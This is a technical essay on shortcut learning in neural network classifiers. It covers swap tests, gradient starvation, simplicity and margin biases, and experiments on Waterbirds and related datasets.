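The first layer isn't always helpful. When Morwani and colleagues initialised a network so that training barely moved its weights (the "lazy regime"), the effective rank of the first layer stayed high throughout. They therefore searched for $P$ directly, leaving the trained network unchanged and minimising

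$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(Px_i), y_i\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(P_\perp x_i), \text{uniform}\big)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term favours a $P$ from which the network can predict the label, and the second favours a complement from which it gives every class the same probability. The researcher chooses the number of directions beforehand. In related swap experiments on language models, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses a method that learns this number too.

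### Results on image classifiers

Morwani and colleagues tested heads trained on top of a fixed ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The inputs $x$ are therefore the network's 2,048 outputs rather than pixels. Each head had one hidden layer of 100 units, which can respond to at most 100 directions, so the architecture alone prevents the head from using most of the 2,048.

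They used four datasets. Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart, and its two-class version has only tench (a fish) and English springer spaniels. Waterbirds contains waterbirds and landbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds in the training images. The fourth is an artificial collage of handwritten digits and photographs of vehicles. The table gives the results for heads whose weights did change substantially in training (the "rich regime"), with $P$ taken from the first layer:

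| | Two-class Imagenette | Ten-class Imagenette | Waterbirds | Collage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions in $P$ | 1 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 93.1% | 79.5% | 91.9% | 99.7% |
| Mixed inputs, matching $y_1$ | 89.9% | 75.9% | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Mixed inputs, matching $y_2$ | 49.5% | 9.3% | 62.5% | 55.2% |
| Change in scores relative to $f(x_1)$ | 29% | 34% | 25% | 39% |
| New model trained outside $P$ | 91.4% | 71.9% | 89.9% | 99.0% |

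In two-class Imagenette, one direction out of 2,048 nearly determines the classifier's answer, yet a new model without access to this direction is almost as accurate as the original. The 62.5% for Waterbirds is chance level, because landbirds make up roughly three quarters of that dataset, so two random pictures have the same label 62.5% of the time.

The dependence on $P$ is strong but not exclusive. The scores changed by 25% to 39%, even though most answers stayed the same. On the collage, the error rate rose almost twentyfold, from 0.3% to 5.9%. This increase is easy to miss when comparing accuracies of 99.7% and 94.2%.

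Morwani and colleagues calculated the Waterbirds accuracies by weighting each combination of bird and background by how common it was in training. The 91.9% therefore mostly measures accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings, and we can infer little from it about accuracy on waterbirds on land.

The ten directions for ten-class Imagenette don't mean that this head used ten times as many cues as the two-class one. As in neural collapse, the number of classes accounts for most of the ten: the average scores of $K$ equally well separated classes span $K-1$ directions, so 1 for two classes and 9 for ten. By this standard, both Imagenette heads are about as narrow as they could be, and the Waterbirds head is the least narrow of the four. (Networks can manage with fewer than $K-1$. Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, describe solutions that place all the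 classes evenly around a circle, which takes only two directions but leaves neighbouring classes closer together in angle.)

In the lazy regime, the search found projections with 1, 15, 6 and 2 directions for the four datasets, in table order. Three of these worked about as well as before. But for ten-class Imagenette, swapping everything outside the 15 directions lowered the accuracy from 80% to 68% and moved the scores by 56%, so calling that head narrow would be an overstatement.

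### How much evidence is left over?

An experiment in *High-Dimensional Search, Low-Dimensional Solution* helps explain the new models' accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to distinguish 100 kinds of object, then replaced its 2,048 output numbers with 128 random combinations of them and trained a new linear classifier on those. This classifier was 80.2% accurate, compared with 82.4% for all 2,048 numbers. When almost any 128 directions carry most of the evidence, removing one or ten of 2,048 should remove little of it.

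The leftover evidence may also largely duplicate the evidence the original model uses. Morwani and colleagues compared the scores of the original and new models within each class, so that agreement about the label couldn't inflate the correlation. The correlation was between 0.91 and 0.94 on the three photographic datasets and 0.79 on the collage. By the formula in the previous section, two equally good features with a noise correlation of 0.91 are worth only about 1.05 independent ones. The heads in these experiments did ignore directions that predict the label, but using those directions as well would not necessarily have given them much more evidence.

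### When the swap test misleads

Mixed inputs may be unlike anything the classifier receives in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. Suppose the representations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ produces $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt2\, r$ from the centre and so outside the disc. The same happens with every shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. The difference is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but it can also trigger behaviour that natural inputs never would.

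A classifier can also pass the swap test while having a fallback. For example, a classifier might use colour when the colour is clear and background when it isn't. If every animal in the data is clearly white or clearly dark, every mixed input is too, so the classifier's answers on the test depend only on colour. But if the colour disappeared, it would switch to the background and usually be right. The swap test only measures what a classifier does with conflicting evidence, so finding out what it does when evidence is missing requires a separate test that sets the components in $P$ to a neutral value.

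Searching for $P$ can also combine a direction that varies but has no effect with one that has an effect but never varies. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this happens. For example, a representation might have two numbers. The first is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, but the next layer ignores it. The second would strongly affect the output, but it is always zero. If we swap the component along the diagonal $(1, 1)$ between an input at $(-1, 0)$ and one at $(1, 0)$, the first input becomes $(0, 1)$. The output then changes greatly, even though neither number affects it for natural inputs.

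Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how large such distortions can be in language models. In one small model, swapping the component along a single learned direction moved the answer about three times as far as swapping the whole internal state. They proved that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest has an opposing effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to reproduce the network's actual effect rather than to produce ever larger effects. The search that Morwani and colleagues used also rewards more confident correct answers, so it could favour exaggerated directions. Their measure of score changes would still reveal the exaggeration, because it compares the mixed input's score with the original's.

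Perhaps the most awkward problem is that the definition depends on units. Suppose two features average $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The score $x_1 + x_2$ combines them optimally, and the leftover direction, $x_1 - x_2$, contains no evidence about the label. If we then record the second feature in units ten times smaller, its values become ten times larger, and dividing its weight by ten keeps the classifier's answers the same. But the weights are now $(1, 0.1)$, and the perpendicular direction $(0.1, -1)$ consists almost entirely of the second feature. A new model trained on that direction is right 84% of the time, so by this definition the same classifier now leaves evidence unused.

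Effective rank has the same weakness. A layer that passes on the two features separately, each with weight 1, has an effective rank of 2. After the change of units, its weights become 1 and 0.1, and its effective rank falls to 1.06. Dividing each feature by the standard deviation of its noise solves the problem in this example, but correlated features need a more complicated correction.

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a common way to count the directions that encode a concept. The method is to fit a linear classifier, remove its direction, fit another, and continue until the classifiers fail. This can count many directions for a single underlying number if an invertible transformation has mixed that number into many coordinates.

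### Representation rank and gradients

The effective rank of the representation itself measures only the spread of the data, so it can't replace the swap test. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) gives an example with three independent random signs, $t$, $a$ and $b$, where $t$ is the label. The representations $(t, a)$ and $(a, b)$ have identical spectra, with the variance spread evenly over two directions. But a classifier can predict the label without error from $(t, a)$, while no classifier can do better than chance from $(a, b)$.

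Directions with little variance can also be useful. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), accuracy was 90.2% for a classifier that used the two directions of greatest variance and 92.3% for one that used all 64. The last few directions had almost no variance but still improved the result.

Gradients show more directly what a classifier uses, because they measure how its output responds to small changes in the input. Averaging the outer products of these gradients over the data gives a matrix called the *average gradient outer product*, $\frac1n \sum_i \nabla f(x_i) \nabla f(x_i)^\top$. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the top eigenvectors of this matrix are the directions in which small changes affect the output most on average.

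But measuring which features a classifier uses by making small changes can give the opposite result from swapping features between images. Consider the score $\tanh(10c) + 0.1g$, where colour $c$ and background $g$ are both $\pm 1$. The $\tanh$ function is almost flat at these values, so the gradient with respect to colour is less than one ten-millionth, while the gradient with respect to background is 0.1. Judged by its gradients, the classifier uses only the background. But swapping a swan's colour for a bear's changes the score by 2 and flips the classification, while swapping the background changes the score by only 0.2. Gradients are the right tool for small perturbations, but they can miss a feature that decides the classification.

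### Deeper networks

The heads in these experiments had one hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues also trained ReLU heads of depth two and three, and the effective rank of the weights still fell during training, though less in the early layers.

More recent measurements on full networks mostly agree. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) finds that a version of effective rank, computed from each layer's features, falls sharply during training in both fully connected digit classifiers and ResNets that classify small photographs. In the largest fully connected network, it fell by a factor of up to 300. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports that in trained networks, small input changes in most directions have almost no effect on the final representation. However, *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) finds that this varies with the training method.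 Three popular image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE, are sensitive to only a few input directions, while a fourth, Barlow Twins, is about equally sensitive to many.

These results concern the features or the encoder, so without a test of the leftover evidence they don't establish narrow dependence in a classifier.

Each weight matrix in a deep network has its own effective rank. Zhang and colleagues measured effective ranks from 1.5 to 71 across all the weight matrices of a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 67. They then used a sampling method to find a second set of weights for the same network, also with perfect test accuracy. One of the matrices that control attention had an effective rank of 2.2 in the first set and 97 in the second. Effective rank therefore depends heavily on how the weights were found, even when the task, architecture and test accuracy are the same.

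Garrod and colleagues instead varied the architecture, training a 20-layer ResNet with different heads on ten-class image datasets. They computed the effective rank of the average scores for each class. With the shallowest head it was about 9, the $K-1$ expected for $K = 10$ equally separated classes. Deeper heads lowered the effective rank, more on handwritten digits than on photographs, while wider heads generally raised it. Among the 45 models trained on digits, those with a lower effective rank tended to be less accurate on new images, although some high-rank models also did poorly.

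## Why training settles on a few directions

A head that relies on one direction out of 2,048 could usually have used more, so the way networks are trained must partly explain why it doesn't. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on the training examples. Once one feature has made the loss small, further training does little to make the network use another.

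### Features compete for the same gradient

Logistic regression shows this most simply. It trains a linear score with the loss $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where $m = y\,s(x)$ is positive if the answer is correct and grows with the classifier's confidence. With very small steps, a training example changes the weights at the rate

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = g(m)\,y x, \qquad g(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The factor $g$ measures how strongly the example still affects the weight update. It is 0.5 when $m = 0$, about 0.05 when $m = 3$, and 0.0025 when $m = 6$.

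Suppose every training input is $y(3, 1)$, so both features predict the label perfectly but the first is three times as large. If both weights start at zero, they grow in the ratio 3:1, and the features' contributions to the score are in the ratio 9:1. If both features also had independent noise of the same size, 3:1 would be the best possible ratio for the weights, like the weights of classifier C in the ten-feature example.

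A network with more layers behaves differently, because it multiplies parameters from successive layers together. For a minimal version, let each weight be the square of a trained parameter, $w_i = u_i^2$. By the chain rule, each weight now grows in proportion to its own size:

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} = 4\,g\,w_1 \cdot 3, \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} = 4\,g\,w_2 \cdot 1.$$

Both weights grow exponentially, the first at three times the rate of the second. Both might start at 0.001, for example. When the first has grown a thousandfold to 1, the second has grown only tenfold (the cube root of a thousand) to 0.01. The first weight then contributes 3 to the score and the second contributes 0.01, a ratio of 300 to 1.

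By this point $g$ has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.05, and learning is slowing. When the first weight reaches 2, the second is still below 0.013. For the second weight to reach 1, the first would have to reach a million. Smaller starting values make the imbalance worse. If both weights start at one millionth, the first weight's contribution is 30,000 times the second's when the first weight reaches 1.

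*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name *gradient starvation* for a closely related effect. It showed that when one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some, the common feature slows the learning of the rarer one. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues defined the term more generally, so that one feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second.

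Even ordinary logistic regression meets this definition. Suppose the inputs are $y(a, 1)$ and training stops when the score reaches 5. The weights are then proportional to $(a, 1)$, so the second feature contributes $5/(a^2+1)$ to the score. Although the second feature is the same in every case, its contribution falls from 5 when the first feature is absent ($a = 0$) to 2.5 when the two are equally strong ($a = 1$) and 0.5 when $a = 3$.

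Pezeshki and colleagues proved that starvation occurs in networks in the lazy regime when two features of unequal strength share some training examples. They assumed that the overlap is slight, and they defined features as directions computed from the network's gradients, which need not correspond to properties such as colour or shape. Morwani and colleagues object that this definition makes the proof's conditions hard to interpret.

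In an accompanying experiment, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in the plane. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then moved the points slightly, so that a straight line could barely separate them. This time the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation did not change this.

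Researchers have compared the problem to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Learning to follow the arrows is harmless, but once a network has done so, no training signal remains to teach it chess.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

The features in the numerical examples were both linear and differed only in strength. Shah and colleagues instead varied how simple the features were, where a simpler feature needs fewer thresholds to separate the two classes. Their simplest building block is a single number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one threshold is enough. In a *k-slab* block, the classes occupy $k$ alternating intervals along the number line, so separating them takes $k-1$ thresholds.

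They combined these blocks into datasets with 50 features. They also created the collage from the previous section, which stacks a handwritten digit from MNIST on a small photograph from CIFAR-10:

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and slabs | one linear block | 49 5-slab blocks |
| Slabs only | one 5-slab block | 49 7-slab blocks |
| Collage | digit: zero or one | photograph: car or truck |
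| Noisy linear and slabs | one linear block that is right 95% of the time | 49 7-slab blocks |

In the two artificial datasets without noise, every feature predicts the label perfectly, so a classifier could use all 50. Shah and colleagues trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on these datasets, then tested them by replacing features with those of other examples, as in the swap test. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, but their scores still separated the classes perfectly when the other 49 were scrambled. A wide network behaved the same way on data with 249 slab features and only one linear feature.

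The results for the collage were similar. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits, and scrambling the photographs hardly changed their scores. But one of them, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The networks could also learn the slabs perfectly once the simplest feature was removed, so neither their capacity nor the amount of data had kept them from learning the other features.

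A network starts learning a linear feature sooner than a 3-slab feature, which is −1 or 1 in one class and 0 in the other. The 3-slab feature identifies the class perfectly, but its average is zero in both classes, so it doesn't help a linear score. A network of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can use the feature if different units respond to its two ends. The units take time to specialise in this way, whereas a linear feature reduces the loss from the first step.

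Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer and data with one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and $d-2$ pure-noise features. After a fixed number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as those on the slab feature, which have barely changed from their random starting values. This holds even if the linear feature separates the classes by a much smaller gap than the slab feature does.

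The noisy dataset is the most surprising case because its simple feature is a worse predictor than the 7-slabs. In 10% of the examples, the linear feature falls in a range that reveals nothing about the class, so a classifier that uses only this feature can be right at most 95% of the time. A classifier that uses any one of the 7-slabs could reach 100%. The networks still did not use the slabs, and their test accuracy was 94% to 95%, even though Shah and colleagues had searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings. The networks' training accuracy was 98.4% to 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the ambiguous examples instead of learning a feature that predicts their class.

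### The margin that training maximises

Training for longer does not necessarily move the decision boundary farther from the data. Under suitable conditions, gradient descent on data that the network can fit perfectly tends toward a *maximum-margin* classifier, but this margin is measured in units of score, relative to the size of the network's parameters, rather than as a distance in the input space.

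In the squared-parameter model, the total squared size of the parameters is $u_1^2 + u_2^2 = w_1 + w_2$. The smallest parameters that give the input $(3, 1)$ a score of 1 correspond to $w = (\tfrac13, 0)$, which ignores the second feature. In ordinary logistic regression, the squared size is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, and the smallest choice is $w = (0.3, 0.1)$, which uses both features. The two models can represent the same classifiers with positive weights, but "maximum margin" means something different for each because parameter size is measured differently.

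Morwani and colleagues worked out what it means for a network with one hidden layer of infinitely many ReLU units. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The features are independent of one another once the label is known.
- One feature, $x_1$, is linear. It is at least $\gamma$ in the positive class and at most $-\gamma$ in the negative class, it comes arbitrarily close to both limits, and $\gamma \ge 1$.
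- No other feature is linear. Each can take the value 0 in the negative class and both −1 and 1 in the positive class.
- At least one of these other features still separates the classes perfectly, with a nonlinear boundary.
- Training uses the cross-entropy loss in the rich regime, takes infinitesimally small steps and converges. (There are some further technical conditions.)

The trained network's score is then

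$$f(x) = \frac{\max(0,\,1+\gamma x_1) - \max(0,\,1-\gamma x_1)}{4\sqrt{1+\gamma^2}}.$$

The score contains no feature except $x_1$, however many others there are.

For example, suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and there are 100 nonlinear features, each exactly 0 in the negative class and −1 or 1 in the positive class. In this theory every hidden unit has parameters of total length 1, and the network's output is an average over its units. The classifier that uses only $x_1$ gives the closest examples a score of about 0.35 on the correct side. The best function that units can build from a single nonlinear feature is $0.2|x_i| - 0.1$, which gives every example a score of only 0.1. Using all 100 features doesn't raise this score, because the network has to divide its units among the features and then average their scores, which are all 0.1.

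In the input space, however, the first classifier's boundary is five times closer than the second's. Changing $x_1$ by 1 takes an example to the first boundary. Reaching the second requires changing the 100 nonlinear features by an average of 0.5 each, a Euclidean distance of $0.5 \times \sqrt{100} = 5$. Training therefore favors the classifier with the closer boundary.

Morwani and colleagues also proved a similar result for the lazy regime, on a much more specialised dataset with $\gamma$ at least 7. On this dataset, changing $x_1$ by an amount of order $\gamma$ flips the network's prediction, while another classifier has a boundary at a distance of order $\sqrt d$.

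The main theorem does not cover a linear feature that is faint compared with the others ($\gamma < 1$), or data with several linear features, which a network may well combine. It also assumes that features are independent given the label and that each separates the classes without error, and natural features rarely meet either condition.

### Averaging features instead of distinguishing them

Training can also produce a fragile boundary when the classifier uses every feature. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies data that form $k$ clusters in $d$ dimensions. Examples in a cluster share a label, but each class contains many clusters, just as "bird" includes swans, penguins and sparrows. The cluster centres all have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular to one another.

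It is easy to construct a robust network for such data by giving each cluster one hidden unit that responds only to it. Frei and colleagues proved that flipping this network's answer takes a change to the input of more than $\sqrt d / 8$, which is the best possible apart from the constant. But they also proved that if training a network with one hidden layer in very small steps succeeds in fitting the data, the resulting network is less robust. It classifies new examples correctly, but a change of order $\sqrt{d/k}$ is enough to flip nearly all of its answers, however wide it is, provided that each class has a fair share of the clusters.

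The damaging change always has the direction $\sum_j y_j \mu_j$ or its opposite, where $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$ and $y_j$ is its label. The input affects only the sign, and the direction is the same for all the possible trained networks.

Frei and colleagues explain the result by comparing the network to a linear classifier that adds up all the cluster directions, $s(x) = \frac1d \sum_j y_j\, \mu_j \cdot x$. With 10,000 dimensions and 100 perpendicular clusters, half in each class and without noise, each centre has length 100 and a score of 1 or −1. The weight vector has length 0.1, so each centre is 10 away from the linear classifier's boundary. In the network with one unit per cluster, that distance is at least 50. An attacker can use all 100 cluster directions at once against the linear classifier, whereas the network is sensitive to only one of them near any given input.

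Parameter size again explains why training favors the averaged solution. If we ignore biases, a unit that responds to 50 perpendicular clusters needs only $\sqrt{50} \approx 7$ times the total squared parameters of a unit that responds to one, while 50 separate units need 50 times as much.

The averaged classifier is linear, so it responds to all 100 clusters through a single direction. Removing that direction shifts each cluster centre by only a tenth of its length, so the clusters remain far apart and a new nonlinear model could still label them accurately. The averaged classifier therefore meets the previous section's definition of narrow dependence.

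Frei and colleagues described the limit that training approaches, but not the steps leading to it. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) followed those steps for exactly perpendicular clusters, small initial weights and a fixed output layer. They proved that each hidden unit's weights become an average of cluster centres in which the centres count almost equally, as Min and Vidal had conjectured earlier in 2024.

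They also trained the network with labels that identified the individual cluster and not just the class. The network then learned separate features, and the two-class classifier built from it had a robust radius of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible. Gradient descent could therefore find the robust solution, but training on two-class labels did not favor that solution. Li and colleagues observed similar averaging in networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs.

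The gap between the two solutions grows only as $\sqrt k$, so averaging matters little when a class has few clusters. The subgroups of a natural class are also unlikely to be perpendicular. Penguins and sparrows, for example, share beaks and feathers, and a robust classifier could use those shared features.

### How the amount of data changes the choice

None of these results suggests that more training data would help, but sometimes it does. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a way to transmit the training labels in as few bits as possible to someone who already has the inputs. One first sends a model $p$, which takes $L(p)$ bits, and then corrects its mistakes. With $N$ training examples, the expected total is

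$$L(p) + N \cdot \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 p(y \mid x)\big].$$

The second term is the number of examples times the average number of bits needed to specify each label given the model's prediction. A simple but unreliable model takes few bits to describe but needs many bits per example, so it gives the smallest total for small datasets. As the dataset grows, a complex and accurate model eventually gives a smaller total.

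Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the task is to decide whether the digit is at least 5. In their Scenario A, the digit always determines the label, and its colour agrees with the label 75% of the time. A model that uses only colour needs about 0.81 bits per label, and one that recognises digits perfectly needs none. The digit model becomes cheaper once

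$$N > \frac{L(\text{digit}) - L(\text{colour})}{0.81}.$$

If the digit model took 4,000 more bits to describe, for example, the switch would come at about 4,900 images.

In Scenario B, the digit is the simpler feature but is no longer the most predictive. 15% of the labels are flipped, so even perfect digit recognition leaves 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. A watermark hidden in the last column of pixels identifies which of two environments the image came from, and the environment and colour together determine the label exactly. But there are 50 different watermarks per environment, and a network has to memorise all 100 to use them fully. The better predictions justify this added complexity only when there is enough data, and the network then switches from the digit to a cue that would fail in any new environment.

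Together, the two scenarios imply that the learner relies on the robust feature only when the dataset size is between a lower limit $N_{\min}$ and an upper limit $N_{\max}$. Below $N_{\min}$ it relies on the simple shortcut, and above $N_{\max}$ it relies on the complex environmental cue. If $N_{\max}$ is smaller than $N_{\min}$, no dataset size works, and the learner goes straight from one unreliable feature to the other as the dataset grows.

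The formula requires a value for $L(p)$. To measure it, Marty and colleagues trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, and added up the extra loss on new examples until the network had learned that feature. By this measure, a feature is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. Across all their configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. This correlation is impressive, but the theory uses measurements of how quickly networks learn each feature by itself, so it doesn't predict the switching points from the data alone. The networks also shifted gradually between features, whereas the theory predicts sudden jumps, and they were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units.

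The formula also clarifies the results of Shah and colleagues. When the simple feature predicts every training label, the labels need no further bits, and no amount of additional data can make a more complex feature worthwhile. Their noisy linear feature leaves one bit of uncertainty in 10% of the examples, or an average of 0.1 bits per label. For the slab model to be worthwhile, a network would then need about ten training examples for each extra bit in that model's description. So collecting more data from the same source can stop a network from relying on a shortcut only if the shortcut mispredicts some of those labels.

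### Are these datasets too artificial?

Few real problems have one feature that needs a single threshold and dozens of equally good ones that need six. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied less extreme cases by varying two properties separately. *Predictivity* is how often a feature agrees with the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it. (The "strength" of a feature in the theory of gradient starvation mixes the two, as they point out.)

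Their datasets had a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often than that. They made the shortcut more available, mainly by multiplying it by a constant, and compared each trained network with the statistically optimal classifier. The optimal classifier also used the shortcut to some extent, but the networks often relied on it much more. They over-relied on a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when it was amplified 64 times more than the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

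Linear models had almost no bias toward the larger feature, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce one. Logistic regression gave the larger feature more influence in the first example because the features there separated the classes perfectly, so the weights could keep growing forever and only their ratio mattered. In these datasets the classes overlap, so logistic regression has one best set of weights, and making a feature 64 times larger just makes its best weight 64 times smaller.

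Hermann and colleagues found the same bias with images. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied more on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour predicted the label less reliably. This may help explain why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

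However, availability may not be a fixed property of a feature. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured availability in trained models and found that it rose as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the label. On Waterbirds, where the network could use more than one shortcut, the measure could miss a shortcut that the network learned later than another.

These results suggest that networks generally prefer available features, but they don't show that networks usually ignore everything else, as they did in the slab datasets. In the photographic datasets from the previous section, much of the evidence that the heads didn't use nearly duplicated the evidence they did use. The slabs were designed to be independent, so ignoring them may discard more information than ignoring features does in practice.

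In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used features that can be made harder to learn one step at a time. Each feature is a string of bits, about half of which matter, and its value depends on whether the number of ones among those bits is odd or even. No single bit predicts the value, so longer strings are harder to learn. Paren compared plain fully connected networks with small transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

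With two features, one of them 8 bits long and 85% accurate, both architectures learned to use the more predictive feature in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. (The transformers also got more training steps as the dataset grew.) The result agrees with the description-length account, since the less predictive feature was never perfectly accurate.

A harder dataset had five short features that were each right 60% of the time and one long feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they mostly failed to use the reliable feature if it was 10 bits or longer. Training on an unlimited supply of new examples improved the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse.

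More varied data seems to have slowed the transformers' training. With a single 18-bit feature and 10,000 training steps, a transformer reached 76% test accuracy on 8,000 examples but only 50% on 80,000, where it couldn't fit even the training data. With ten times as many steps, it reached 100% on the same 80,000 examples. The description-length account has no term for the number of training steps, so it can't predict this difference. Paren cautions against using the results to rank the two architectures, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings.

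## What happens when the features a classifier relies on shift

Researchers can test whether a trained network relies on a few features by changing one of them, leaving the rest of the evidence alone, and measuring how far accuracy falls. In experiments with photographs, medical images and text, accuracy often falls a long way, though not always because the classifier used too few features.

### Birds on the wrong background

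*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known test, the Waterbirds dataset, which consists of photographs of birds pasted onto photographs of landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

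Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on these images until it classified all of them correctly. On new images with the same mix of backgrounds, it was 97.3% accurate. But its *worst-group accuracy*, its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was only 60.0%. Fitting the few unusual training images may have raised even that figure. When the researchers stopped training early, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

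Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained the same kind of network on several versions of the data. They tested each network on ordinary Waterbirds images and on the same birds against plain grey:

| Backgrounds in training | Worst-group accuracy, land and water backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
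|---|---|---|
| unrelated to the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| match the bird 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| always match the bird | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| plain grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Removing the background barely reduced accuracy, but a background that contradicted the bird reduced it a lot. The network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised birds about as well as the other networks when the background was removed. When the background was misleading, this network usually classified the image by the background instead of the bird.

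The network in the last row is a useful control because it could not have learned that backgrounds predict birds, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 75.2%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore reduce accuracy about as much as a learned shortcut does, so low worst-group accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network learned a shortcut.

Kirichenko and colleagues got almost the same results when they reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was the misleading feature. When birds and backgrounds matched perfectly in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%, but it was 92.7% when they removed the birds.

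### Why held-out accuracy looks fine

People usually evaluate a classifier on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but wasn't used for training. If two classifiers give different answers on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of this data, their accuracies can differ by at most $\varepsilon$. In the Waterbirds dataset, the bird type doesn't match the background in 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 5%. A classifier that used only the background would therefore get 95% accuracy on held-out data with the same mix, but 0% on both mismatched groups. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

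More held-out data gives a more precise estimate of the same average. If the two features always agree in the source, $\varepsilon$ is zero, and no amount of data from that source can distinguish a classifier that uses the bird from one that uses the background.

The more fragile classifier can have higher held-out accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues modified a Waterbirds network, raising its worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% but lowering its accuracy on the training mix of backgrounds from 98.1% to 94.2%. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have kept the original. That would be the right choice if the mix never changed, because the background helps predict the label there.

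Reporting accuracy separately for each group solves the problem, but only for someone who already knows which feature to group by.

### Missing features and ignored features

A network that fails when the feature it relies on most shifts might not have learned the other features, or it might represent them but have a head that gives them too little weight. For example, one network might compute only how white an animal is, while another computes both whiteness and outline but gives outline a weight of zero. The two networks would give the same answer for every image. Replacing the head would be enough to fix the second network, but the first would have to learn to represent outline.

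The modification that Kirichenko and colleagues made to the Waterbirds network can tell these cases apart. They call it *deep feature reweighting*:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze everything except the last layer.
2. Collect a small set of examples with equal numbers from every group, so that the misleading feature no longer predicts the label.
3. Discard the last layer and train a new linear one on this set.
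4. Measure worst-group accuracy again.

If accuracy recovers, the representation must have contained the other features in a form that a linear head can use. If it doesn't, those features are probably missing, although they could be present in a form that only a nonlinear head can use.

The test covered Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to identify blond hair, which few of the men have. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" are more common in contradictions. In CivilComments, the task is to identify toxic comments, which mention demographic groups more often than other comments do.

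| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% |
| Waterbirds, no pretraining | 6.9% | 53.9% |
| CelebA, no pretraining | 39.8% | 85.0% |

On the two image datasets, most of the problem came from the classification head. The text results are less clear, since a worst-group accuracy of 70% to 75% could also reflect missing features or hard examples.

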